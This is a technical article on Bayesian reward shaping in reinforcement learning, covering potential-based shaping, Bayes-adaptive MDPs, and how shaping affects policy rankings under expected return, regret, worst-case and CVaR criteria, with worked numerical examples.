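# Bayesian reward shaping when the true reward is uncertain, and what it guarantees about the optimal policy

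## Reward shaping, policy invariance and three kinds of uncertainty

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In many tasks, rewards are rare. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching the far side of a large building, it moves more or less at random at first and may take a very long time to get there even once. Shaping adds smaller rewards along the way to guide it, but the agent may learn to collect these and neglect the task.

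In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged whatever the task. Their theorem concerns a task with one definite reward. Bayesian methods are for cases where the agent or its designer is unsure what the true reward is, how the environment works, or whether the advice behind the extra rewards is any good, and they put a probability distribution over the possibilities. Whether the 1999 guarantee still helps depends on which of these is uncertain, and on what "best behaviour" means for an agent that doesn't know which world it is in.

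### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a,s′) for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. R is the true reward, by which people finally judge the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent can see it.

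A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps cuts a reward to about 35% of its face value. Two functions keep track of expected returns. V(s) is the return that a policy can expect from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible values, V\* and Q\*. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, set out the equations that tie the two together:

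Q\*(s,a) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV\*(s′)], where V\*(s) = maxₐ Q\*(s,a)

An agent that knows T and R can solve these by standard numerical methods and then pick, in each state, the action with the highest Q\*. In reinforcement learning proper, the agent lacks that knowledge and has to estimate the values from experience.

### The potential-based shaping theorem

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that a task has two states, A and B, and a goal. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can go back to A or move to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. All other rewards are zero. Starting from A, the best plan is to move to B and then to the goal, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

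To encourage progress, a designer now adds a bonus of 5 for every entry into B. Walking through earns 5 + 9 = 14. Shuttling between A and B forever earns 5 immediately and every two steps after that, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.81) = 26.3. An agent that maximises this total never reaches the goal. A bonus below about 2.1 would have been harmless, but to work that out the designer has to know how much the goal is worth and how long the loop is, which is roughly what the agent was supposed to learn.

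Ng, Harada and Russell's solution, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, was to pay for changes of position instead of arrivals. A potential function Φ gives each state a number for how promising it is, and the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states, where the agent gains reward by climbing and loses it by descending. If Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, entering B earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and leaving it loses 5, so a full lap from A is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The step to the goal earns 10 − 5 = 5, so the walk from A to the goal is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as without shaping.

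The same cancellation happens on every path through every MDP. Add up the discounted shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and the sum telescopes. If one stops after k steps there is a leftover of γᵏΦ(sₖ), which shrinks to nothing so long as γ is below 1 and the potential stays bounded. In tasks that end, the usual precaution is to set the potential to zero at the end, as at the goal above. The shaped return of any policy is therefore its true return minus Φ(s₀), and since the starting state is the same whichever policy the agent follows, no policy gains on another. Apply this to an agent that starts in s and takes action a, and the result is

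Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the value under the shaped reward. The correction depends on the state and is the same for all actions in it, so the ranking of actions survives. At B, the true values are 10 for finishing and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for turning back. The shaped values are 5 and 3.1. The gap is 1.9 both times.

This is the sufficient half of the theorem, and it holds however inaccurate Φ is. Even a potential that rates dead ends highly leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but an accurate one speeds up learning. Kim and colleagues point out that in the ideal case Φ equals V\*, and an agent that looks only one step ahead already acts optimally. In the example, Φ(A) would be 9 and Φ(B) would be 10. The moves from A to B and from B to the goal then have a shaped reward of 0, while moving back from B to A has −1.9, so the agent can recognise that mistake immediately, without having visited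 the goal.

Wiewiora compared two agents running Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects it after each step. One agent receives potential-based shaping, while the other receives none but starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections, and under the usual rules for picking actions they behave identically. A potential therefore works as an initial guess about values, which experience then overwrites. A bad guess can still slow learning, and if the starting values are below the optimal ones, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal for the first time. This initial guess is close to a Bayesian prior, though a potential alone doesn't include a measure of confidence in the guess.

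The necessary half claims that no other form of shaping is safe across the board. If F is not a difference of potentials, then there is some MDP in which it makes the wrong policy optimal. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, adapt the original construction, which runs roughly as follows. From F itself one can build a candidate potential, and if F does not have the potential form then on some move it pays an amount Δ more than that candidate allows. Build a world in which the agent chooses between going directly to a final resting state and going there by way of the suspect move. Set the true rewards so that the direct route is better by Δ/2. The shaping hands the detour an extra Δ, and now the detour is better by Δ/2. (If F pays too little instead, the two routes swap roles.)

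This claim concerns guarantees that hold in every environment. In a particular task, many other additions may be harmless, such as a bonus of 2 for entering B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, and potential-based shaping is only some of them. A designer who knows the task exactly could use the others too, but one who is unsure of the rewards or the transitions mostly can't, and has more reason to want potential-based shaping because it preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

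### Beliefs and the Bayes-adaptive MDP

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution p(M) over the MDPs it might be facing. After a history h of states, actions and rewards, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(M|h) ∝ p(h|M) p(M)

Each candidate MDP gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the events that actually occurred.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives, as the simplest model of an unknown reward, a lever that pays either 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. The prior is a Beta distribution, which is defined by two counts, one for payouts and one for blanks. If the agent starts with one imaginary payout and one imaginary blank, then sees three real payouts and one real blank, the counts become 4 and 2, and the expected payout rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The number of imaginary pulls, here two, is the prior's pseudo-count. If the agent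 had started with a hundred of each, the same four pulls would have moved its estimate only to 103/204, or about 0.505. A distribution of this kind over possible true rewards is a reward posterior, and the average reward under it is the posterior-mean reward.

Such an agent has an awkward planning problem, because what it does now affects what it will know later. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) handles this by making knowledge part of the state. In Lidayan and colleagues' formulation, a BAMDP has:

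- states ⟨s,h⟩, each combining the physical state s with the whole history h (one can equally write ⟨s,b⟩, where b is the posterior that follows from h);
- the same actions and discount factor as the underlying MDPs;
- as the reward for an action, its average true reward under the current posterior;
- transitions that average over the posterior to give the chances of each next state and reward, and then append what the agent saw to the history.

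Everything uncertain about the original task now appears as ordinary chance in a larger task whose rules the agent knows. The optimal values satisfy

V\*(s,b) = maxₐ E[r + γV\*(s′,b′)]

where the expectation is over the reward r and next state s′ that belief b predicts, and b′ is the updated belief. Because b′ sits inside the value on the right, an action can be worth taking for what it teaches. A policy that solves this equation is Bayes-optimal: it earns the highest expected return, learning period included, averaged over the prior.

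According to the *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* survey, most model-based work assumes a known reward function and an uncertain transition function, because dynamics are often hard to model in advance while the reward comes from knowledge of the domain. Kim and colleagues make the same assumption. The definition extends easily to an unknown reward by adding the reward's parameters to the belief. Both *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treat reward and transitions as unknown from the start, and this wider definition is the relevant one here.

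A BAMDP can be very large. With |S| physical states, up to |S|ᵗ combinations of state and belief are reachable after t steps, even when only the transitions are uncertain. Five states and ten steps can give nearly ten million. Only tiny problems can be solved exactly, so guidance could help a planner or learner here too. Since a BAMDP is itself a kind of MDP, one can define a potential on beliefs as well as on physical states, and Lidayan and colleagues prove a version of the 1999 theorem for such potentials.

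### What the agent can observe

In the mildest case, as with the lever, the agent doesn't know the true reward beforehand but observes it after each action. Pulling the lever enough times corrects a mistaken prior about it, and the number of pulls needed depends on the pseudo-count. Errors about levers the agent never pulls can last forever.

The uncertainty may instead be about the shaping advice, while the agent receives the true reward as usual. The advice is a potential or a bonus, perhaps taken from a rule of thumb or experience with a similar task, and it may be wrong. The theorem guarantees that any fixed potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a bad one can only waste time, but a bad plain bonus can change what the agent ends up doing. In both cases the agent can test the advice against real rewards, so a Bayesian can treat the quality of the advice as another unknown to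 learn about. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) needs no outside advice because it uses the agent's own current estimate of V as the potential. This potential changes during learning, so the method needs its own convergence proof, which the paper provides for the case where the agent stores its values in a table.

The problem is worst when the agent never observes the true reward and has only evidence about it, such as human demonstrations or a designer's proxy reward. Inverse reward design addresses this case by treating the proxy as evidence of what the designer wanted. More acting does not help, because the agent's experience does not reveal how well it is doing under the true reward. Potential-based shaping still preserves the optimal policy for whatever reward the agent plans with, but that reward may be wrong.

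The invariance theorem makes this last problem harder. Since potential-based shaping never alters the optimal policies, observing optimal behaviour can never show whether a reward includes such shaping. Someone who watches a person walk from A to B to the goal cannot tell a reward of 10 at the goal from a reward of 4.5 for entering B, −5 for turning back and 5 for finishing. The posterior may therefore stay spread over several rewards however much evidence of one kind comes in. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* studies such ambiguities and discusses how combining several sources of data, or behaviour from several tasks, can remove some of them.

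### What "optimal" means under uncertainty

Lidayan and colleagues give an example in which the possible meanings lead to different results. A caterpillar hatches on a weed next to a bush. Each meal on the weed is worth 21, and crawling from one plant to the other gives a reward of −5. With probability 0.1 the bush offers meals worth 150, and otherwise it offers nothing. The caterpillar finds out which by trying to eat there. The table gives expected returns for γ = 0.95, the value they use, and for a much less patient caterpillar with a lower γ.

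| Plan | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eat at the weed forever | 420 | 42 |
| Go to the bush and stay there regardless | 280 | 10 |
| Try the bush, and return to the weed if it is bare | 600 | 13.6 |
| Go to the bush, already certain that it has food | 2,845 | 145 |

The true MDP's optimal policy is the one a fully informed caterpillar would follow, which is to move to the bush if the bush has food and stay on the weed if it doesn't. The 1999 theorem is about optimality in this sense. A learner can at best arrive at this policy eventually.

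A Bayes-optimal learner behaves in the best way from the start, taking its uncertainty into account. For the patient caterpillar, this means trying the bush once and acting on the result, which gives an expected return of 600.

Another objective is to find the best policy under a fixed posterior, where the agent follows a single rule from physical states to actions and never revises it. The caterpillar then compares 420 with 280 and stays on the weed, since the comparison leaves out the value of what it would learn by visiting the bush. This objective is a mistake as a model of a learner, but it is reasonable when there is nothing more to learn, as when a designer has all the evidence about the reward that there will ever be and must deploy a fixed policy.

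Such a policy can be suboptimal in every MDP the agent considers possible. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) describes two equally likely MDPs, each with two states and three actions: stay, switch 1 and switch 2. Always taking switch 1 is optimal in one MDP, and always taking switch 2 is optimal in the other. A memoryless agent that takes either switch does worse than zero on average, because a wrong guess loses more than a right guess gains. Its best policy is to stay, for a return of zero. That policy is optimal in neither MDP, and no mixture of the two optimal policies would produce it.

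Bayes-optimal learners do keep learning, and one might expect them to reach the true MDP's optimal policy in the end. They need not. Look at the column for γ = 0.5. Trying the bush is worth 13.6 and the weed 42, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar never leaves. If the bush does have food, it forgoes a return of 145. Nor will later evidence correct it, because meals at the weed carry no information about the bush. Its choice is still the right one given what it knows, since nine times out of ten the trip would have been for nothing. (With these payoffs the trip becomes worthwhile once γ exceeds about 0.82.)

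A footnote in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that Bayesian estimates converge to the truth, under certain assumptions, when the samples are random, but a Bayes-optimal agent picks its own samples and may ignore some state-action pairs entirely. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a narrower guarantee. If the agent's predictions under the policy it is following converge to the true environment, its estimate of that policy's value also converges to the true value, but this does not extend to policies it doesn't follow.

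*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that Bayesian policies do approach the optimal value in ergodic MDPs, roughly those in which every state always remains reachable. The proof relies on a form of discounting under which the agent looks further ahead over time, so that the reward lost to a one-off period of exploration becomes negligible. Most work on shaping instead uses a constant γ, which keeps the agent's horizon fixed. By the formula in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with γ = 0.9 places 99% of its weight on the next 44 steps, however long it has been running. At γ = 0.5, shaping that preserves Bayes-optimal learning will leave the caterpillar on its weed.

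## What survives when many reward functions are possible

Suppose again that the designer has no more evidence to gather and must choose one fixed policy. The designer also knows the transitions and has a reward posterior that assigns probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to n candidate rewards. Each policy π then has n returns, J₁(π), …, Jₙ(π), one per candidate. Whether shaping changes the best policy depends on how the designer compares these lists of returns.

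Take two equally likely rewards and only two policies. Policy A earns 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Policy B earns 4 under both. There are four common ways to choose between them:

- Expected return is the average of the list, weighted by probability. A wins by 5 to 4. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, point out that maximising it is equivalent to planning with the posterior-mean reward, and that this disregards the uncertainty.
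- Worst-case return is the smallest number in the list. B wins by 4 to 0.
- Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for whichever reward is true. A falls short by 0 or 4 and B by 6 or 0. The minimax-regret choice is the policy with the smaller maximum, which is A.
- CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the mean of the worst outcomes. If "worst" means the worst half, it is 0 for A and 4 for B, so B wins.

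Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue for minimizing maximum regret rather than maximizing worst-case return, which they consider too conservative. A policy incurs regret only where some other policy would have done better under the same reward. A maximum regret of 4 also guarantees that no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 4, whichever reward is true.

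Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer a weighted mix of expected return and CVaR. For a posterior made up of separate samples they compute CVaR as

CVaR_α(X) = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }

where α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. One of their tests concerns a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but its distribution has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled rewards and α = 0.99, the policy with the best expected return never replaces anything. The policy with the best CVaR always replaces parts in the oldest of the four machine states and sometimes does so in the two states before it.

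### One potential for every reward

The telescoping sum contains no true rewards. If the designer adds the same potential-based shaping under every candidate, then for every policy π and every candidate i

J′ᵢ(π) = Jᵢ(π) − Φ(s₀)

It follows from the definitions that expected return, worst-case return and CVaR all fall by Φ(s₀) for every policy, so shaping doesn't change how they rank policies. Regret doesn't change, because the best policy's return falls by the same amount. If the starting state is random, the average of Φ(s₀) takes the place of Φ(s₀).

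Suppose Φ(s₀) = 8. A's returns become 2 and −8, and B's become −4 and −4. A still has the higher expected return (−3 against −4), and B still has the higher worst-case return (−4 against −8). The regrets are still 0 and 4 for A and 6 and 0 for B. A potential of 8 in every state would produce these returns. At γ = 0.9, it subtracts 0.8 from the reward at each step, which adds up to a discounted total of 8 over an endless task. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises every value by c.

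The argument works for any criterion that changes by exactly c when a constant c is added to every return. Two examples are Brown and colleagues' mix of expected return and CVaR, and entropic risk, −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)], which *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) offers as a smoother alternative to CVaR. The argument does not work for a criterion with a fixed target. For example, a designer who maximises the chance of earning at least 3 prefers B, which always earns at least that much. After the subtraction, neither policy ever reaches 3, so the preference disappears unless the designer lowers the target to −5.

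*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves a converse for single trajectories. If a change of reward lowers the return of every possible trajectory from the start by the same constant, the change must be potential-based, except on transitions that the agent can never reach.

### A separate potential for each reward

The ideal potential, V\*, differs between candidate rewards, so a designer might compute a separate potential Φᵢ for each one. Candidates can also end up with different potentials by accident, since each reward that a program infers from demonstrations may contain an arbitrary potential of its own.

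When each reward has its own potential Φᵢ, the return of policy π under reward i becomes Jᵢ(π) − Φᵢ(s₀). Expected return falls by Σ pᵢΦᵢ(s₀) for every policy, so the ranking by expected return stays the same. As long as the probabilities stay fixed, this is equivalent to ordinary potential-based shaping of the posterior-mean reward with the average potential Σ pᵢΦᵢ. Regret is also unchanged, because it is a difference between returns under the same reward and the constant cancels. Worst-case return and CVaR depend on how returns compare across rewards, so the different constants can change how these criteria rank policies.

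Subtract 8 under the first reward and nothing under the second. A now earns (2, 0) and B earns (−4, 4).

| Criterion | A and B before | Choice | A and B after | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 and 4 | A | 1 and 0 | A |
| Maximum regret | 4 and 6 | A | 4 and 6 | A |
| Worst-case return | 0 and 4 | B | 0 and −4 | A |
| CVaR, worst half | 0 and 4 | B | 0 and −4 | A |

A's advantage over B is still +6 under one reward and −4 under the other. The subtraction has nevertheless changed the worst-case choice from B to A, as would any subtraction of more than 4. Allowing the agent to randomise between the two policies reduces the change but doesn't prevent it. Such an agent would choose B every time before the subtraction and A with probability 0.8 after it.

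In decision theory, Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared criteria of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) lists two relevant axioms. The first is that adding a constant to the whole table should not change the choice, and according to the slides, all the criteria satisfy it. The second, "bonus invariance", is that adding a constant to a single column should not change the choice. Shaping with a common potential requires only the first axiom, while shaping with separate potentials requires the second, which worst-case return violates.

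An experiment by Brown and colleagues shows this effect on a planned policy, although they don't present it as shaping. An agent crosses a grid of white and red cells whose penalties it doesn't know, after seeing a demonstration that visits only white cells. The policy with the best CVaR takes a shortcut through a red cell. The experimenters then subtract the demonstrator's return under each sampled reward and optimise CVaR again. For any one reward, that return doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so subtracting it has exactly the same effect as using a separate potential for each reward. The new policy avoids red cells altogether. Before the subtraction, the worst cases were rewards that penalise white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, which favour a short path. After it, red cells become the main risk because the demonstrator also incurs the penalties for white cells.

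Worst-case return and CVaR need a zero point that means the same thing under every candidate reward function, and the evidence may not provide one. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues ran into the same problem with their risk-averse planner and concluded that rewards need a reference point. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) subtracts the average return of a reference distribution of trajectories from the policy's return under each candidate.

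Subtracting a reference stops separate potentials from affecting the criterion, but the result can then depend on which reference is chosen. In the example, if A is the reference, A scores (0, 0) and B scores (−6, 4), so A has the better worst case. If B is the reference, A scores (6, −4) and B scores (0, 0), so B has the better worst case.

Minimax regret compares a policy with the best policy for each candidate reward. If Φᵢ = V\*ᵢ, the shaped return Jᵢ(π) − V\*ᵢ(s₀) is exactly minus the regret. A designer who shapes each candidate with this ideal potential and then maximises the worst case is therefore minimising the maximum regret, perhaps without intending to. Minimax regret may be the better criterion, but it is harder to compute when the designer knows only bounds on the rewards. Regan and Boutilier's exact method repeatedly solves an integer program with a binary variable for each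 state-action pair.

### Shaping that is only roughly potential-based

Much of the shaping used in practice is not potential-based. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards written by language models. These rewards leave out the discount factor in the potential difference and may include penalties for stagnation, so the paper claims no invariance for them. One can still limit the damage if the shaping is close to some potential-based term.

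Let F differ from γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) by at most ε on every transition. The bound on the loss is again a derivation from the definitions, in three steps. First, the errors change the return of any policy by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Second, let π\* be the best policy under the true reward and π′ the best under the shaped reward. By its own standard π′ is at least as good as π\*, so J′(π′) ≥ J′(π\*). Third, convert both sides back to true returns. The constant Φ(s₀) cancels, and each side can be off by ε/(1 − γ), so

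J(π\*) − J(π′) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

The bound does not depend on the true reward, so it holds under every candidate. If the same F applies under all of them, choosing a policy by shaped expected return, worst-case return or CVaR loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) on that criterion. For minimax regret the same argument gives 4ε/(1 − γ), because the errors also affect the best policy against which regret is measured.

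An agent can lose nearly as much as the bound allows. Suppose two levers give rewards of 1 and 0.81 per pull forever, with γ = 0.9. Shaping that subtracts 0.1 from the better lever's reward and adds 0.1 to the worse one's changes the rewards to 0.90 and 0.91. The agent then chooses the worse lever and gets a true discounted return of 8.1 instead of 10, a loss of 1.9 against a bound of 2.

In other tasks the bound far exceeds the actual loss. In the two-state task, the bonus of 5 for entering B made the agent shuttle forever and forgo a return of 9. Even the best-fitting potential (about −4.8 at A and −2.2 at B) leaves ε at 2.15 and the bound at 43. The bound is looser for long horizons because the factor 2/(1 − γ) rises from 20 at γ = 0.9 to 200 at γ = 0.99.

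The bound is more informative for some common mistakes. A designer who omits the discount factor and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward is off by (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on each step, so the loss is at most twice the largest potential, whatever γ is. A milestone bonus of m that the agent can collect only once can cause a loss of at most m. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* similarly distinguishes one-time bonuses, which avoid repeated accumulation but can still change which trajectory the agent prefers, from bonuses on every step, which can favour delaying the end of the task.

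The closest published result is in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which shows that the largest difference between two rewards bounds the difference in any policy's return, and derives a regret bound from that. The raw difference can be large even when the rewards differ only by a harmless potential, so several researchers have looked for distances that ignore potentials. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes one, EPIC, which bounds the regret from optimising one reward when the other is true. *STARC* (2023) argues that this bound covers only optimal policies, and that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as *STARC* defines it.

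STARC distances first map all rewards that differ by potential-based shaping to a single representative. They do the same for rewards that differ only in how reward is spread over an action's possible next states, provided the action's average reward is unchanged. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret based on one such distance. Unlike EPIC, STARC distances depend on the transition probabilities, so a designer who is also unsure of the dynamics would have to compute one for each candidate environment.

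### Bonuses that a posterior can justify

The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* says that shaping that isn't potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the MDP. Knowing which transitions are possible is often not enough to allow other kinds of shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that for certain transition graphs, potential-based shaping is still the only addition that preserves the optimal policies for every reward function. Knowing something about the size of the rewards is more useful, and a reward posterior contains such information.

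Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a good action and an inferior one. The gap between their true values is 5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, and a rule of thumb gives the inferior action a bonus of 2. If the gap is 5, the good action still looks better by 3, so the bonus does no harm. If the gap is 1, the agent takes the inferior action and loses 1. The expected loss is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

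This calculation applies to an agent that eventually learns the true reward but keeps receiving the bonus. An agent that plans once with the posterior-mean reward faces an average gap of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. It takes the good action in both cases and loses nothing, and the same holds for any bonus below 4.2.

For the learner, a bonus b keeps the optimal action whenever g is larger than b. To keep it with probability at least α, the designer can go up to

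b_α = the largest b for which P(g ≥ b) ≥ α

staying just below this value to avoid a tie. In the example b_α is 5 for α = 0.8 but only 1 for α = 0.9. The rule is derived from the gap alone, but its formula is the one that Brown and colleagues give for value at risk, applied to g. They criticise value at risk for ignoring how bad the tail is. That matters less for a bonus, because it does damage only when the gap is smaller than b, so the agent loses less than b when the rule fails. The expected loss is therefore at most (1 − α)b. If the designer isn't sure which action is better, g may be negative under some candidates, but there the bonus favours the optimal action anyway. Only the probability that g lies between 0 and b counts as risk.

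With many decisions, a bonus collected later can affect an earlier choice. The loss bound covers this case too. An agent that takes a suboptimal action in some state loses at least that action's gap, counting from that state. If every such gap is larger than 2ε/(1 − γ), the loss would exceed the bound, so the agent cannot be making the mistake. Let g_min be the smallest gap between an optimal and a suboptimal action anywhere in the task. Shaping within ε of a potential-based term then keeps the policy optimal with probability at least α if

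P(g_min > 2ε/(1 − γ)) ≥ α

If g_min has the same distribution as g above and γ = 0.9, the test permits an ε just under 0.25 for α = 0.8 and just under 0.05 if certainty is required. The test is conservative because the bound is. In the two-state task, the only choice is at B, where the gap is 1.9. Bonuses for entering B pass the test only up to about 0.22, although the true limit is about 2.1.

To apply the test, a designer could draw 2,000 reward functions from the posterior, solve the MDP for each, and record its smallest gap. The limit for α = 0.95 is the smallest gap left after discarding the 100 lowest. Separate potentials do not change these gaps, because they shift the values of all actions in a state equally.

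The scale of the rewards is a bigger difficulty. Doubling every reward doubles every gap but leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so no one can tell from perfect demonstrations whether a gap is 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues infer rewards by assuming that the demonstrator makes occasional errors, and fewer when more is at stake. Error rates then give some information about the gaps, but the estimate depends on how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be, and a designer who gets this wrong may approve too large a bonus.

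Users can also provide information about magnitudes. Regan and Boutilier ask the user yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least b. Each answer tightens an upper or lower limit on that reward. A designer who has such limits but no probabilities can replace the quantile with the smallest gap consistent with the limits.

The table compares the three kinds of shaping on each criterion. The last row covers an agent that eventually learns the true reward while the shaping continues.

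| Criterion | Same potential under every reward | Separate potential for each reward | Same shaping under every reward, within ε of a potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Ranking kept | Ranking kept | Loss at most 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Minimax regret | Ranking kept | Ranking kept | Increase in maximum regret at most 4ε/(1 − γ) |
| Worst-case return | Ranking kept | Ranking can change | Loss at most 2ε/(1 − γ) |
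| CVaR | Ranking kept | Ranking can change | Loss at most 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Return under the true reward | Ranking kept | Ranking kept | Loss at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and none if g_min > 2ε/(1 − γ) |

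## Shaping on beliefs and Bayes-optimal learning

When an agent keeps learning, an extra reward can also change how the agent explores. Lidayan and colleagues ask which extra rewards leave the best way of learning unchanged. They treat a learning algorithm as a policy for the BAMDP. The Bayes-optimal learner is then the BAMDP's optimal policy, so shaping theory can apply to it.

### The value of information and the value of opportunity

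Write h₀ for the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. The optimal value of a BAMDP state ⟨s,h⟩ splits into two parts:

- The value of opportunity, V\*(⟨s,h₀⟩), is the return that a Bayes-optimal learner could expect from physical state s with only its initial beliefs.
- The value of information, V\*(⟨s,h⟩) − V\*(⟨s,h₀⟩), is how much the learner's experience so far has changed that expectation.

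Both are easy to compute for the patient caterpillar (γ = 0.95). If it is at the bush and hasn't yet tried to eat there, it has a 10% chance of meals worth 150 forever, for a return of 3,000. Otherwise it wastes one meal, crawls back and lives on the weed. The average is

0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × (−0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420) = 637

When it is on the weed, it has to crawl over first, so the value there is −5 + 0.95 × 637 = 600. The two values of opportunity are therefore 637 and 600. The other entries in the table follow from the same payoffs.

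| Place and knowledge | Total value | Value of opportunity | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weed, nothing learned | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Bush, nothing learned | 637 | 637 | 0 |
| Weed, knows the bush has food | 2,845 | 600 | 2,245 |
| Bush, knows it has food | 3,000 | 637 | 2,363 |
| Weed, knows the bush is bare | 420 | 600 | −180 |
| Bush, knows it is bare | 394 | 637 | −243 |

Some entries are negative, even though finding out that the bush is bare is useful, because they are measured against what the caterpillar expected beforehand. A caterpillar on the weed that knows the bush is bare stays put and earns 420, while one that doesn't know makes the trip for nothing and earns 351. But the caterpillar expected 600 before finding out, so the entry is 420 − 600 = −180, which includes the disappointment as well as the usefulness of the information. Averaged over the prior, good and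 bad news cancel and only the usefulness is left, which on the weed is 0.1 × 2,245 − 0.9 × 180, or about 62.

Many common algorithms leave out the value of information. Lidayan and colleagues model them as certainty-equivalent learners, which always follow the policy with the highest average return under their current beliefs, as if those beliefs would never change. A certainty-equivalent caterpillar assumes that after one meal at the bush it would crawl back to the weed no matter what it found, so it values that meal at 15 + 0.95 × 394 = 389 instead of 637. (The paper prints 369, but its formula gives 389.) It therefore never leaves the weed. Eating at the weed once and then following the best plan is worth 21 + 0.95 × 600 = 591, which is 9 less than leaving immediately. Repeating this mistake forever loses 9/(1 − 0.95) = 180, the difference between 600 for the best plan and 420 for never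 leaving. In general, a learner's regret, averaged over the prior, is the expected discounted sum of such step-by-step shortfalls, according to one of the paper's lemmas.

An extra reward helps if it steers the learner towards choices with smaller shortfalls. Bonuses for rarely visited states approximate the value of information, and bonuses for getting closer to a known goal approximate the value of opportunity. They mislead the learner when the approximation is poor. A well-known example is the "noisy TV", a screen that shows random images. A learner that gets a bonus for whatever it fails to predict can watch the screen forever, even though the images have zero information value because they never help it earn more true reward.

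### Potentials that depend on beliefs

A belief potential φ gives a number to each history, or to each combination of physical state and belief. The shaping reward after step t is

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

The number of different states visited so far is a simple example. A potential on physical states alone cannot express it, because the agent can visit the same state early or late in its exploration.

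Suppose a designer wants the impatient caterpillar (γ = 0.5) to be more curious and gives it a direct bonus of 100 for finding out whether the bush has food. The caterpillar finds out on the second step, so the bonus is discounted to 50 and raises the value of the trip from 13.6 to 63.6. The trip is now worth more than staying on the weed, which is worth 42, even though staying is better under the original reward, given the caterpillar's own beliefs and discounting.

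Now let φ be 100 once the caterpillar knows the answer and 0 before that. The discovery brings a shaping reward of 0.5 × 100 = 50, and every later step brings 0.5 × 100 − 100 = −50. Discounted back to the moment of discovery, the later rewards add up to −50, which cancels the initial 50. The trip is still worth 13.6, and the caterpillar that plans correctly stays at home.

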